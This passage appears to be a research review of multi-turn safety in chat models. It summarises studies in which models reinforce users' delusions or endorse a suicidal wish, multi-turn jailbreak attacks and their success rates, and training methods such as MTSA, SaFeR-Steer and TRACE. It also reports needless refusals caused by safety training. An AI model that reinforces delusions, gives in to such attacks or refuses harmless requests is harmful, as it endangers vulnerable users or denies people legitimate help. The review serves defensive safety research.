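| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of replies that broke the self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI says this increase is statistically significant. If each conversation had ten replies and each reply failed independently, the share of conversations with at least one bad reply would rise from 29% to 65%, though real failures probably cluster in fewer conversations. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on live users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

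Because these scores average over all the turns, they can't show whether failures become more common late in a conversation. Scores also can't be compared across reports. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored 92.4% on self-harm in the May report and 81.6% in the August one.

### The same distress with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues ran the best-controlled independent test so far. They created 30 fictional users from 40 public reports of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Some of these users believed the AI was conscious or godlike, some depended on it emotionally, and some believed they had a spiritual mission. A Qwen model played the users in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six assistants.

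Each user appeared in two versions. In one, the user became increasingly distressed and, in the last four turns, talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. In the other, the distress followed the same schedule, but the user also held the delusion. Both versions opened with the same ordinary turns, so a difference in the assistant's behaviour should come mainly from the delusion and its consequences.

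Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The smaller models also directed users to help less often when the conversation involved a delusion. OLMo-3-7B did so at least once during the last four turns in 22% of those conversations, compared with 66% of the conversations without a delusion. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 11% and 37%.

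The models detected the user's distress but didn't act on it. When the researchers had them assess the distress before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate nearly every time, with or without the delusion.

Length alone does not explain these results. When the user wasn't delusional, all six assistants pointed to help more often late in the conversation, when the distress was worse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so even earlier when the user was delusional. Varying how long the user stayed mildly or moderately distressed made no measurable difference on average. However, the talk of self-harm always came in turns 13 to 16. No version of the experiment put it in turn 1, so the growing distress could have hidden a small effect of length.

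The assistant's earlier replies may matter more. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer referrals to help (a correlation of −0.44). In the other conversations, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that every unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt", which makes it harder for the model to intervene later. That is plausible, but a model inclined to go along with users might both accept more premises and intervene less, even if neither caused the other. To test whether the history has an effect, researchers could give the same model two fixed histories, one in which the assistant accepted the delusion and one in which it did not, and compare the next replies.

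The researchers suspect that the better models learned from training examples that reward comforting a person without endorsing the belief. They didn't train any models to test this, and such examples could have one turn or sixteen. They also note that real cases have involved much longer conversations than theirs. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), another simulation study, used only slightly longer conversations, with 150 tests of up to 20 rounds on DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. It argues that the danger lies less in any single violation than in the dependence that builds up when a model comforts someone over a long conversation.

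### Drift away from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, looked for the cause inside the model. Language models can play many characters, and fine-tuning teaches them to play a helpful assistant by default. The researchers wanted to know whether a model stays in that role during a long conversation.

The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They then averaged each model's internal representations over the tokens of its replies. Subtracting the average for the characters from the average for the default assistant gives a direction called the Assistant Axis. The further a reply lies along this axis, the more its representation resembles the default assistant's.

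The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the default in coding and writing help but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models and with three simulated users. The messages that moved the models most were emotional disclosures, demands that they reflect on their own nature or describe their experience, and requests to write in a particular voice.

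Little of this movement, which the researchers call drift, seems to accumulate. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. In one conversation, Qwen started in the role of a criminal adviser, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

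If that is right, a therapy-like conversation moves the model mainly because the user's messages become more emotional. Training on good replies to such messages might help even if the examples were short. But the user's latest message also depends on what the assistant said earlier, so the history could still affect the model indirectly.

The link between drift and harm is looser. The researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies at the assistant end were very rarely harmful. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, and only the demon gave many harmful answers. The evidence on distressed users is limited to individual cases in which a person or a model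 played the user. In one, Qwen assured a user that they were not losing touch with reality, although their relatives were worried. In another, Llama was cautious at first but later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

### Corrections during the conversation

To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping. While the model is writing, software changes its internal representation h at several layers:

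h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 5 and the current position is 2, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 5 or more, h doesn't change. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their original data, which is about where ordinary assistant replies lie.

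With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers measured this reduction on 1,100 prompts that told Qwen or Llama to play a harmful character, not on conversations with distressed users. For those conversations, they replayed individual cases with the same user messages and capping switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognised the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. The researchers don't claim these were the best possible replies, and a real user would have responded differently to the new replies.

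Capping has not become a general solution. The three models were not frontier models, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a November follow-up on Qwen, found that thresholds set in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary replies in some language lie below the English threshold, capping will alter them even when nothing is wrong.

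OpenAI's correction uses text instead. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) observed that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. In May, the company introduced safety summaries, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise ordinary chats.

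Suppose the man looking for his former partner makes his threat in one chat and asks about property records in another. The second chat contains only the question u, so the model samples its reply from π(a | u). If a summary s of the threat is added to that chat, the model samples from π(a | s, u) instead. The summary supplies the missing history when the model replies, without changing its parameters or training examples.

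A summary could also help a model that learned safety from fragments, because a reason to refuse that was 27 turns away, or in another chat, would appear in a short note. But this doesn't remove the weakness, because without a summary the model still has to rely on whatever its training taught it about distant remarks.

The May update did include new training, both to recognise warning signs within a conversation and to use the summaries carefully. This makes the results difficult to assign to one cause:

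| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI credits the gains in single conversations to the updates as a whole. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe replies to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries.

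The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance in more than 4,000 evaluations, but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who had said nothing alarming. The summaries also cover only suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, so they would not record a growing delusion or attachment unless it led to one of these. The model that writes them also has to identify a remark as dangerous before the user asks the later question that makes the danger clear.

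A summary can make things worse, depending on which model writes it. Aquilina and colleagues had the four open assistants summarise the conversation before each reply. The odds that the assistants would direct the user to help fell by about 39%, and they confirmed delusions somewhat more often, perhaps because the summary repeated the user's beliefs back to them. An explicit check for delusional beliefs, followed by advice on how to respond, helped most, but the assistants were unreliable at the check. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed.

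## Training on whole conversations

Even a model trained on complete 40-turn dialogues would encounter unfamiliar histories in use, because in a real conversation it writes all the earlier replies itself. In a training dialogue, a person or another model usually wrote the 39 replies before the last one, and the developers filtered out the bad ones. If the model gave the man some help finding his former partner in turn 12, it has to answer his question in turn 30 with that mistake in the history, and it may never have trained on anything similar.

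### How one mistake can lead to more

Engineers met this problem earlier in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying an expert. A self-driving car that copies a good driver learns from recordings made in the middle of the lane. If a small error takes it towards the edge, it encounters views that aren't in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another error.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. Suppose the copy has a probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert at each step. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which restates their result, the copy's total loss over T steps can then exceed the expert's by an amount of order

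min(T, εT²)

The expected loss grows with the square of the task's length, T, because a copy that never gets back on track after its first mistake also loses every later step. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is about ε when ε is small. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and on average it spoils about half of the task, so the expected loss is about εT²/2 steps.

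The table applies this to a chat model that has a 1% chance of an unsafe reply at each turn while its history is clean, and shows the average number of unsafe replies per conversation.

| Turns | Mistakes don't affect later replies | Every reply after the first mistake is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

Going from 10 turns to 100 multiplies the number of unsafe replies by 10 in the first case and by about 70 in the second.

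The result is only an upper limit. It assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, whereas a good assistant could word a refusal in many ways. It also allows for a copy that never recovers from a mistake, though chat models often do. Recovery matters at least as much as avoiding the first mistake. If the model in the table had a 50% chance of returning to safety after each unsafe reply, a 100-turn conversation would contain about two unsafe replies instead of 37.

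The usual response is on-policy training, in which the model writes its own replies during training and an expert or a scoring system corrects it in the situations those replies lead to. Ross and Bagnell extended such methods in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014).

On-policy training is not guaranteed to work in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, a learner that can consult an expert does no better than one that only copies the expert. Intuitively, advice can't help if no later action can undo a mistake. An assistant can nearly always still refuse the next request, so conversations are probably less difficult than the worst case.

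*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that a learner can also avoid the quadratic growth if it knows how its surroundings react to each action. In a conversation, this would mean knowing what the user will write next. Developers can't know that, so they use simulated users.

### Recorded attacks with safe endings

The simplest multi-turn training sets pair recorded attacks with safe replies and involve no on-policy training. Ren and colleagues built one such set, SafeMTData, using their own attack, ActorAttack. They argued that safety training covers openly harmful requests but misses related requests that look harmless. The set has 1,680 dialogues, averaging about five turns each.

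Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, introduced a much larger set, XGuard-Train, with 30,695 dialogues of about the same length. They took 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories and made between two and five attack plans for each. They then used their X-Teaming attack to carry out the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. When an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal that explains the problem and fits the conversation.

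The earlier replies stayed in the history, including some that had already partly helped the attacker. Training on these conversations can therefore teach a model to refuse even after it has cooperated. But if the loss covers every assistant reply, the model also trains on the replies that led up to the harmful one.

To compare the two sets, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned small models on general chat data alone and with each safety set added, using about 14,000 of the XGuard-Train dialogues. These are the attack success rates for Qwen-2.5-7B:

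| Training data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General data only | 21.4% | 79.2% |
| With SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| With XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Each training set gave the best protection against the attack that had produced it. SafeMTData barely changed X-Teaming's success rate, and XGuard-Train changed ActorAttack's only slightly. XGuard-Train had a larger effect on ActorAttack with Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the attack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%.

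The paper gives two sets of results for Llama against X-Teaming. Its text gives 22.6% after training on XGuard-Train and 49.1% after training on SafeMTData, but its table gives 52.2% and 93.7%. The table's figures are labelled as coming from a stronger version of the attack, with 50 plans per task and up to ten turns, so the lower figures probably come from the standard version. In both sets, Llama did better after training on XGuard-Train.

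X-Teaming succeeded much more often in longer conversations against a Llama 3 8B model trained on SafeMTData. With ten plans per task, its success rate rose from 19.5% in two-turn conversations to 92.7% with eight turns, then fell to 87.8% with ten. These percentages fit a set of 41 tasks, so the drop amounts to two tasks. The training dialogues averaged five turns, but these results don't show that the training stopped protecting the model beyond that length, since longer conversations also gave the attacker more attempts and more room to carry out its plan.

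SafeMTData did protect against some other unfamiliar attacks. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the dataset cut the success rate of Crescendo from 34% to 8%, and that of RedQueen, in which the user claims to be preventing harm, from 25% to 0.5%. However, the model also refused far more harmless requests, so it had not simply become better at recognising attacks.

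Both datasets are fixed, so every model trains on the same conversations. Lu and colleagues used SafeMTData to train Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, so at least two of the three learned from histories written by another model. A fixed dataset also can't adapt as a model improves, and may keep repeating attacks the model already resists.

### Attacker and defender in alternation

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together. They made the attacker by fine-tuning Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, on 100 examples chosen for variety from a set of 400. In each example, the attacker assesses the conversation so far and then writes its next message. The defenders were Llama 2 7B and a separate copy of Zephyr.

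Training had three rounds, each with these steps:

1. The attacker pursues 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns with the current defender. The round also includes 1,000 harmless prompts, to keep the defender useful.
2. The defender writes alternative replies to the same history, and the conversation continues separately from each one.
3. A reward model scores the endings for safety and helpfulness.
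4. Training makes the reply that led to the better ending more likely. The attacker trains on its own more and less successful messages.

In the first round, the defender gave too many harmful replies, so the researchers revised them with the help of a safety prompt. In later rounds, the researchers used only replies the defender wrote itself. The attacker also improved between rounds, so the defender faced new attacks as it learned to resist the old ones.

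The table shows attack success rates on Zephyr. The first attack uses the attacker from the end of training, and the other two were not used in training.

| Attack | Before training | After one round | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTSA's final attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 19.5% |

The success rates of the two outside attacks fell by about the same proportion as that of MTSA's own attack. This is better evidence of general protection than the results for either fixed dataset. But Guo and colleagues drew the attacker's four types of strategy from a review of earlier attacks, so the defender's training may already have covered some of the ideas behind ActorAttack and RedQueen. MTSA also helped against many-shot attacks in the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

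Guo and colleagues also tested MART, an older method that alternates attack and defence in single exchanges. On CoSafe, a set of multi-turn safety tests, Zephyr gave harmful replies 41.2% of the time before training, 26.8% after MART and 18.8% after MTSA. MART achieved 64% of the reduction that MTSA did. The two methods differ in more than the number of turns, so this is another rough comparison of single-turn and multi-turn training.

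### A tutor that adapts to the model

The *SaFeR-Steer* method uses a tutor, a prompted model that plays the user and marks the replies. Before using the tutor, the researchers prepare in two stages. They first expand single questions about images into scripts of up to ten user messages. Some scripts are harmless, some hide a risk, and some are strong attacks that have already worked on another copy of the model.

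The second stage is supervised training on the filtered dialogues described earlier, which other models wrote from these scripts.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on another 2,000 scripts, three quarters of which have at least seven turns. The model being trained now writes all the assistant's replies. The tutor scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then adjusts the next message in the script to exploit that reply. The model goes through five conversations from each starting point. Training makes the replies in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

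The researchers tested how much the adaptive user contributes by going back to fixed user messages in the third stage. For the 3B model, the share of benchmark dialogues that passed on safety fell from 55.6% to 51.1%. Supervised training alone had reached 41.6%, so about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning remained with fixed messages. Having the model practise on its own replies may therefore matter more than having the user respond to them.

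The training carried over to unfamiliar dialogues in SafeMT, the outside benchmark described earlier, but less well as the dialogues approached eight turns. The method also worked on a larger 32B model, whose safety score on SaFeR-Steer's own benchmark rose by 33.2 points after supervised training and by 48.5 points after the full method.

### Deciding which reply to blame

A conversation may go wrong in turn 8 because the model accepted a premise in turn 3 that it should have questioned. Training requires determining which replies to encourage or discourage, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

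MTSA deals with this by comparing two replies, a and a′, that have exactly the same history. Let R and R′ be the scores of the conversations that follow from them. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of a than that of a′. The loss is

(Δ/η − (R − R′))²

where η is a constant that sets how far the model may move in one round. If η is 1 and the endings score 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is smallest when Δ = 0.7, which means that training has roughly doubled the odds of a relative to a′. An early reply can therefore receive credit for a good ending several turns later. A single continuation is a noisy measure, though, because the ending also depends on what both sides happened to write in between.

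*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) estimates how much each turn contributes to an attack, then reuses those estimates to build preference data for training the defender.

SaFeR-Steer scores the whole trajectory instead. If rₜ is the score for turn t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = λ × (lowest rₜ) + (1 − λ) × (average rₜ)

Suppose nine turns score 1, one scores 0, and λ is 0.5. The average is 0.9, even though the model may have explained how to commit a crime in the turn that scored 0. The reward combines the lowest score with the average, so it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Ten turns that each score 0.9 have the same average but earn a reward of 0.9.

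This reward penalizes the first failure much more than the second. A perfect conversation earns 1, and one complete failure lowers that to 0.45, but a second lowers it only to 0.4. The model therefore has a strong incentive to avoid a first failure but a weak incentive to avoid another. A smaller λ would make the penalties more equal, but it would also let good turns offset a bad one.

The reward also doesn't show which turn was bad. Suppose four of the five conversations in a group get a reward of 0.9, and the fifth, with one bad reply and nine good ones, gets 0.45. The group average is 0.81, so training makes every reply in the first four conversations more likely, with a strength of 0.09, and every reply in the fifth less likely, with a strength of 0.36. The effect on good replies should even out over many groups, since they also appear in good conversations, but in longer conversations,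 more good replies are penalized along with the bad one.

Removing this reward from the 3B model's training lowered its average safety score from 55.6 to 51.1 and its helpfulness score from 70.3 to 65.9. The effect was largest on STEER-VLS, one of the benchmark's five parts, where safety fell by 7.0 points and helpfulness by 12.2. Removing the supervised stage lowered the average safety score about seven times as much as removing the reward did.

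### Learning to recover

A model needs training dialogues that contain unsafe replies to learn how to recover from them, but SaFeR-Steer discarded all such dialogues from its supervised data. The model sees its own failures only in the third stage, where they stay in the history and the tutor keeps scoring the replies that follow. It seems to learn from them, since the trained 3B model usually returned to safe replies by the last turn.

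Researchers at Facebook created recovery data before ChatGPT existed. For *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) took four-message excerpts from conversations between people and chatbots, each ending with an offensive or otherwise unsafe message. Crowdworkers wrote an objection to that message, and others wrote a polite reply that accepted the objection. The final set has 7,881 examples.

Chatbots of the time often responded to such objections by repeating the offence or attacking the user. BST 2.7B, one of the better ones, apologised in 19.2% of its replies before fine-tuning on the new data and in about 90% afterwards. An automated classifier rated 76% of its replies safe before the training and all of them afterwards. In 83% of comparisons, human raters thought the new replies were more likely to lead to a civil conversation.

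Ung and colleagues say they aimed to improve how a model responds to criticism, not to make it safer in the first place. Their examples also depend on a user who objects. An attacker who has just obtained something harmful will ask for more, so the model would have to detect the mistake on its own.

The examples are also fragments, with only three messages before the failure. This suggests that a model can learn to recover from a recent and obvious mistake without training on whole dialogues. But a short example can't show the connection between harmful help the model gave in turn 12 and the user's return to the subject in turn 30.

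Recovery training can also teach a chatbot to apologise too often. Ung and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training data to prevent this. In one version, only the ordinary conversations included descriptions of the speakers, so the chatbot could use a missing description as a sign that it should apologise. That chatbot wrote "sorry" in 25% of its replies in general conversation, and only 40% of those replies were appropriate.

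Developers can now build better examples by keeping the unsafe reply in the history but excluding it from the loss, as described earlier. To avoid the problem with the apologies, the data also needs long, harmless dialogues with nothing to correct.

### Needless refusals

Most dialogues in an attack dataset consist of several innocent-looking questions followed by a refusal. A model can fit this data by learning to recognise attacks, or by becoming more likely to refuse anyone who asks about a sensitive subject. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that training on SafeMTData made models less useful, and *TRACE* describes needless refusals and lost ability as common results of safety fine-tuning.

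Lu and colleagues measured the problem most thoroughly in their work on X-Boundary. They used several methods to train Llama 3 8B on data built from SafeMTData, then tested each resulting model with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how methamphetamine harms the body. The last column below shows the average refusal rate over four such tests.

| Training method | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Needless refusals |
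| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.5% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 8.0% | 37.2% |
| Preference training | 17.5% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 14.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut successful attacks by two thirds or more, but the model then refused more than a third of the harmless requests. The results were worse for Qwen2.5-14B, which refused 47% of the harmless requests after fine-tuning, up from 5%. ActorAttack still succeeded against it 52% of the time.

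The multi-turn data was at least partly responsible. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with circuit breakers on single-turn data only, Crescendo succeeded 30% of the time and the average needless refusal rate was 12%. Adding multi-turn data reduced Crescendo's success rate to 12% but raised the average needless refusal rate to 31%.

Their explanation is that the model represents harmful requests and borderline harmless ones in similar ways, so a defence that targets the first also hits the second. X-Boundary adds a term to the circuit-breaker loss to separate them:

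max(0, cos(r, b))

Here r is the representation of a refusal to a harmful request in the model being trained, and b is the original model's representation of a borderline harmless request with a helpful answer. Minimising the term pushes the two representations apart. The researchers used 500 borderline requests, with answers from GPT-4o.

Adding those requests as ordinary training data, without the new term, cut needless refusals on Qwen2.5-7B from 31% to 19%. With the term, needless refusals fell to 12%, the same as after single-turn training, and Crescendo's success rate was 16%. One of the four tests shares its source with the 500 requests, but refusals also fell on the other three. So needless refusals don't seem to be an unavoidable result of multi-turn training, at least for single requests.

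All four tests consist of single requests, so they can't show whether a model becomes overcautious late in a harmless conversation, where training on attack dialogues might do the most damage. HarmAmp's benign scenarios, described earlier, would be a better test.

It is unclear whether MTSA increases or reduces needless refusals. Guo and colleagues report a 5.62% increase, but in their results table, Zephyr's score for mistaken refusals on XSTest, which Lu and colleagues also used, improves from 0.283 to 0.231.

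Multi-turn safety data can also damage unrelated skills. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on school mathematics problems was 0.70 after training on general data, 0.63 with XGuard-Train added, and 0.33 with SafeMTData added instead. Llama's scores hardly changed, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data.

### Cost and simulated users

On-policy training takes more computation than learning from a fixed dataset because the model has to write new conversations. SaFeR-Steer has 2,000 scripts averaging 7.3 turns, and the model generates five conversations from each, so one pass requires about 73,000 replies, each scored by the tutor. With 100-turn scripts, it would require a million replies, most of them with far longer histories. The training software also limits a conversation to 10,240 tokens, or about 20 turns at 500 tokens per turn, the rate in the earlier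 40-turn example. SaFeR-Steer lists the extra computation among its method's limitations.

Guo and colleagues' figures imply that MTSA uses an estimated 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone. (They give the increase as 16.96%, but they divide the extra tokens by the new total.) They argue that the method saves a third of the training tokens, and that training on a token takes more compute than generating one. But their comparison covers only conversations of at most five turns. A method that generated one new continuation from every turn to the end of the conversation would need 15 replies for a five-turn conversation and 5,050 for a 100-turn one.

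Simulated users are the other weakness. SaFeR-Steer's tutor both writes the attacks and marks the replies, so the model could learn to satisfy this particular tutor. The researchers concede that synthetic conversations can't fully cover real use, and they had people check samples for realism. They report that all three annotators gave the same answer on 91% to 93% of the dialogues checked from the final datasets. That share would include any dialogues all three found unrealistic, so it doesn't show how many seemed realistic.

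MTSA's attacker depends on hand-made templates, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation. It also becomes less effective in longer conversations. On their scale, the harmfulness of the replies it obtained peaked at 3.49 in the third turn and fell to 2.15 by the eighth. They attribute the decline to attack strategies designed to succeed in the first few turns. If developers simply ran this attacker for 100 turns, the defender would get little training against late attacks.

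### From ten turns to a hundred

None of these training sets contains a dialogue close to 100 turns long, so protection at that length would have to carry over from much shorter conversations. There is some reason to expect that it would, because a model that rarely fails and recovers quickly leaves few unsafe replies in the conversation, and turn 60 of such a conversation may resemble turn 10 in the ways that matter for refusing. Also, most of the decline in safety in Salmani and Lewis's experiment came within six turns, a length these datasets cover.

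But even if training carries over perfectly to longer conversations, a small risk per turn adds up. After SaFeR-Steer training, an estimated 80% of test dialogues would get through ten turns without a reply that the judge scored as harmful, compared with 9% before. If the risk stayed the same at every later turn, only about 11% of equally difficult conversations would get through 100 turns (0.8¹⁰). On SafeMT, the trained model's failure rate rose with dialogue length, which suggests that the risk per turn may increase.

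The many-shot experiments showed a similar limit. Training on attacks of up to ten shots made models more resistant, but added shots still reduced that resistance at the same rate. Training on ten-turn dialogues also doesn't teach a model to connect a question in turn 30 with a threat in turn 3.

A direct test would require no new training, because Rahman and colleagues have published their safety-trained models. Other researchers could run those models and the versions trained only on general data through Salmani and Lewis's 101-message conversations.

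## Single-turn training with better objectives, and safeguards that read the conversation

If training on single exchanges were enough, developers could avoid much of the expense of multi-turn safety data. The best argument that it is enough is that different attack conversations can lead to much the same harmful answer, so if training makes that answer unlikely wherever it might come up, the preceding conversation matters less. On this view, earlier single-turn training failed in dialogues because its examples were used badly in the loss, and a better loss could fix the problem without longer examples.

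### DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, started from a weakness in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO compares the two replies, so it pushes the safe reply up less and less once that reply is well ahead of the harmful one, even if the model is still unlikely to write it. Their objective, DOOR, trains on the two replies separately:

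L = − log π(y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) − (2/β) log σ(−β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here x is a harmful request, y⁺ a refusal, y⁻ a harmful reply and π₀ the model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The second term makes the harmful reply less likely. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to tokens that signal a refusal, such as "cannot".

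DOOR and W-DOOR both worked well against attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of these attacks fell from 54.7% to 5.5% with DOOR and 3.4% with W-DOOR. Crescendo's success rate fell only from 52.1% to 48.9% with DOOR and 44.7% with W-DOOR. W-DOOR reduced Crescendo's success rate more on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, from 55.4% to 34.7%.

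Zhao and colleagues call the multi-turn gains marginal and suggest that a lack of multi-turn or long training data may be why. But circuit breakers, a different method whose harmful training examples were also single exchanges, did much better in the same test on Llama, limiting attacks to a 21.3% success rate.

### TRACE's three changes

*TRACE*, the October 2026 method mentioned earlier for its 400 single-turn examples, changes the objective in three ways. (An August paper on a different defence, also called *TRACE*, takes nearly the opposite approach and trains on the accumulated history at each turn of a dialogue.)

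The first change decides which tokens of a refusal matter most. It uses a copy of the model from which someone has removed the "refusal direction", the internal direction associated with refusing. For each token yⱼ of the refusal, with cⱼ as the text before it, TRACE computes

rⱼ = log π₀(yⱼ | cⱼ) − log π_abl(yⱼ | cⱼ)

where π_abl is the altered copy. The score is high if the token is much more likely in the original model. TRACE then adds a discounted share of the scores that come later:

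Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁, with λ = 0.5

Suppose the refusal begins "I cannot help", and the scores are 0.6 for "I", 1 for "cannot" and 0 for everything after that. If each word were weighted only by its own score, "cannot" would get the most weight. When later scores are included, "cannot" stays at 1, but "I" rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. Training therefore gives the most weight to the first word, where the model has to start refusing.

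TRACE's second change applies to the harmful reply. It picks up to ten tokens in the reply whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. At each of these positions, it builds a probability distribution that gives half the weight to the harmful token and spreads the other half over that token and the model's ten most likely next tokens. Training then moves the model's predictions away from this distribution. TRACE includes the likely alternatives because the model might otherwise replace one harmful word with another.

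The math in the paper's appendix casts some doubt on this explanation. A training step lowers an alternative's score if the listed tokens together have less than half of the total probability, and raises it if they have more. The ten most likely tokens will usually have more than half, so this part of TRACE may often make the alternatives more likely.

The third change is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Many methods do this by mixing in ordinary examples. TRACE adds a penalty to the loss:

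L = L₁ + L₂ + μ‖∇(L₁ + L₂)‖

L₁ and L₂ are the losses for the refusal and the harmful reply, ∇ is the gradient, and μ is a constant. A large gradient means a training step changes the model a lot, so the penalty favours smaller changes. TRACE approximates the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient a second time at a nearby point. For an 8B model, this increased training time from 2.1 to 3.0 hours on one GPU.

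### Attack results and ablations

The researchers trained five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared TRACE with ordinary supervised training, DOOR, W-DOOR, X-Boundary, DPO and two DPO variants, using the same 400 training examples for every method. The seven multi-turn attacks included Crescendo, ActorAttack, STAR and X-Teaming. An attack counted as a success if any reply helped it, even if the model refused later. The table shows the average success rate over the seven attacks.

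| Model | As released | Best rival method | TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | unclear | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

(One entry is unclear because the paper's figures for the released Qwen-3.5-27B match those for Llama on all seven attacks, which looks like a copying error.)

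TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. On two standard multiple-choice tests, accuracy fell by at most 1.23 percentage points. On Llama, ordinary supervised training on the same examples left the average attack success rate at 60.3%, which is 33 percentage points higher than with TRACE, and the difference is due to the objective alone.

Most of this came from the weighting of refusal tokens. Llama's average attack success rate was 50.4% without that weighting and 34.9% without the loss on harmful replies. Removing the gradient penalty reduced the rate to 20.9% but lowered scores on the multiple-choice tests by another 1.3 and 2.9 points.

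The results also depend heavily on the settings. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 increased Llama's average from 27.1% to 37.4%, and raising the token budget from 10 to 20 increased it to 46.6%, which is worse than leaving out the loss on harmful replies. The researchers chose the settings using the same benchmarks they report results on, so the Llama figures are probably optimistic. The other models still improved with similar settings, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

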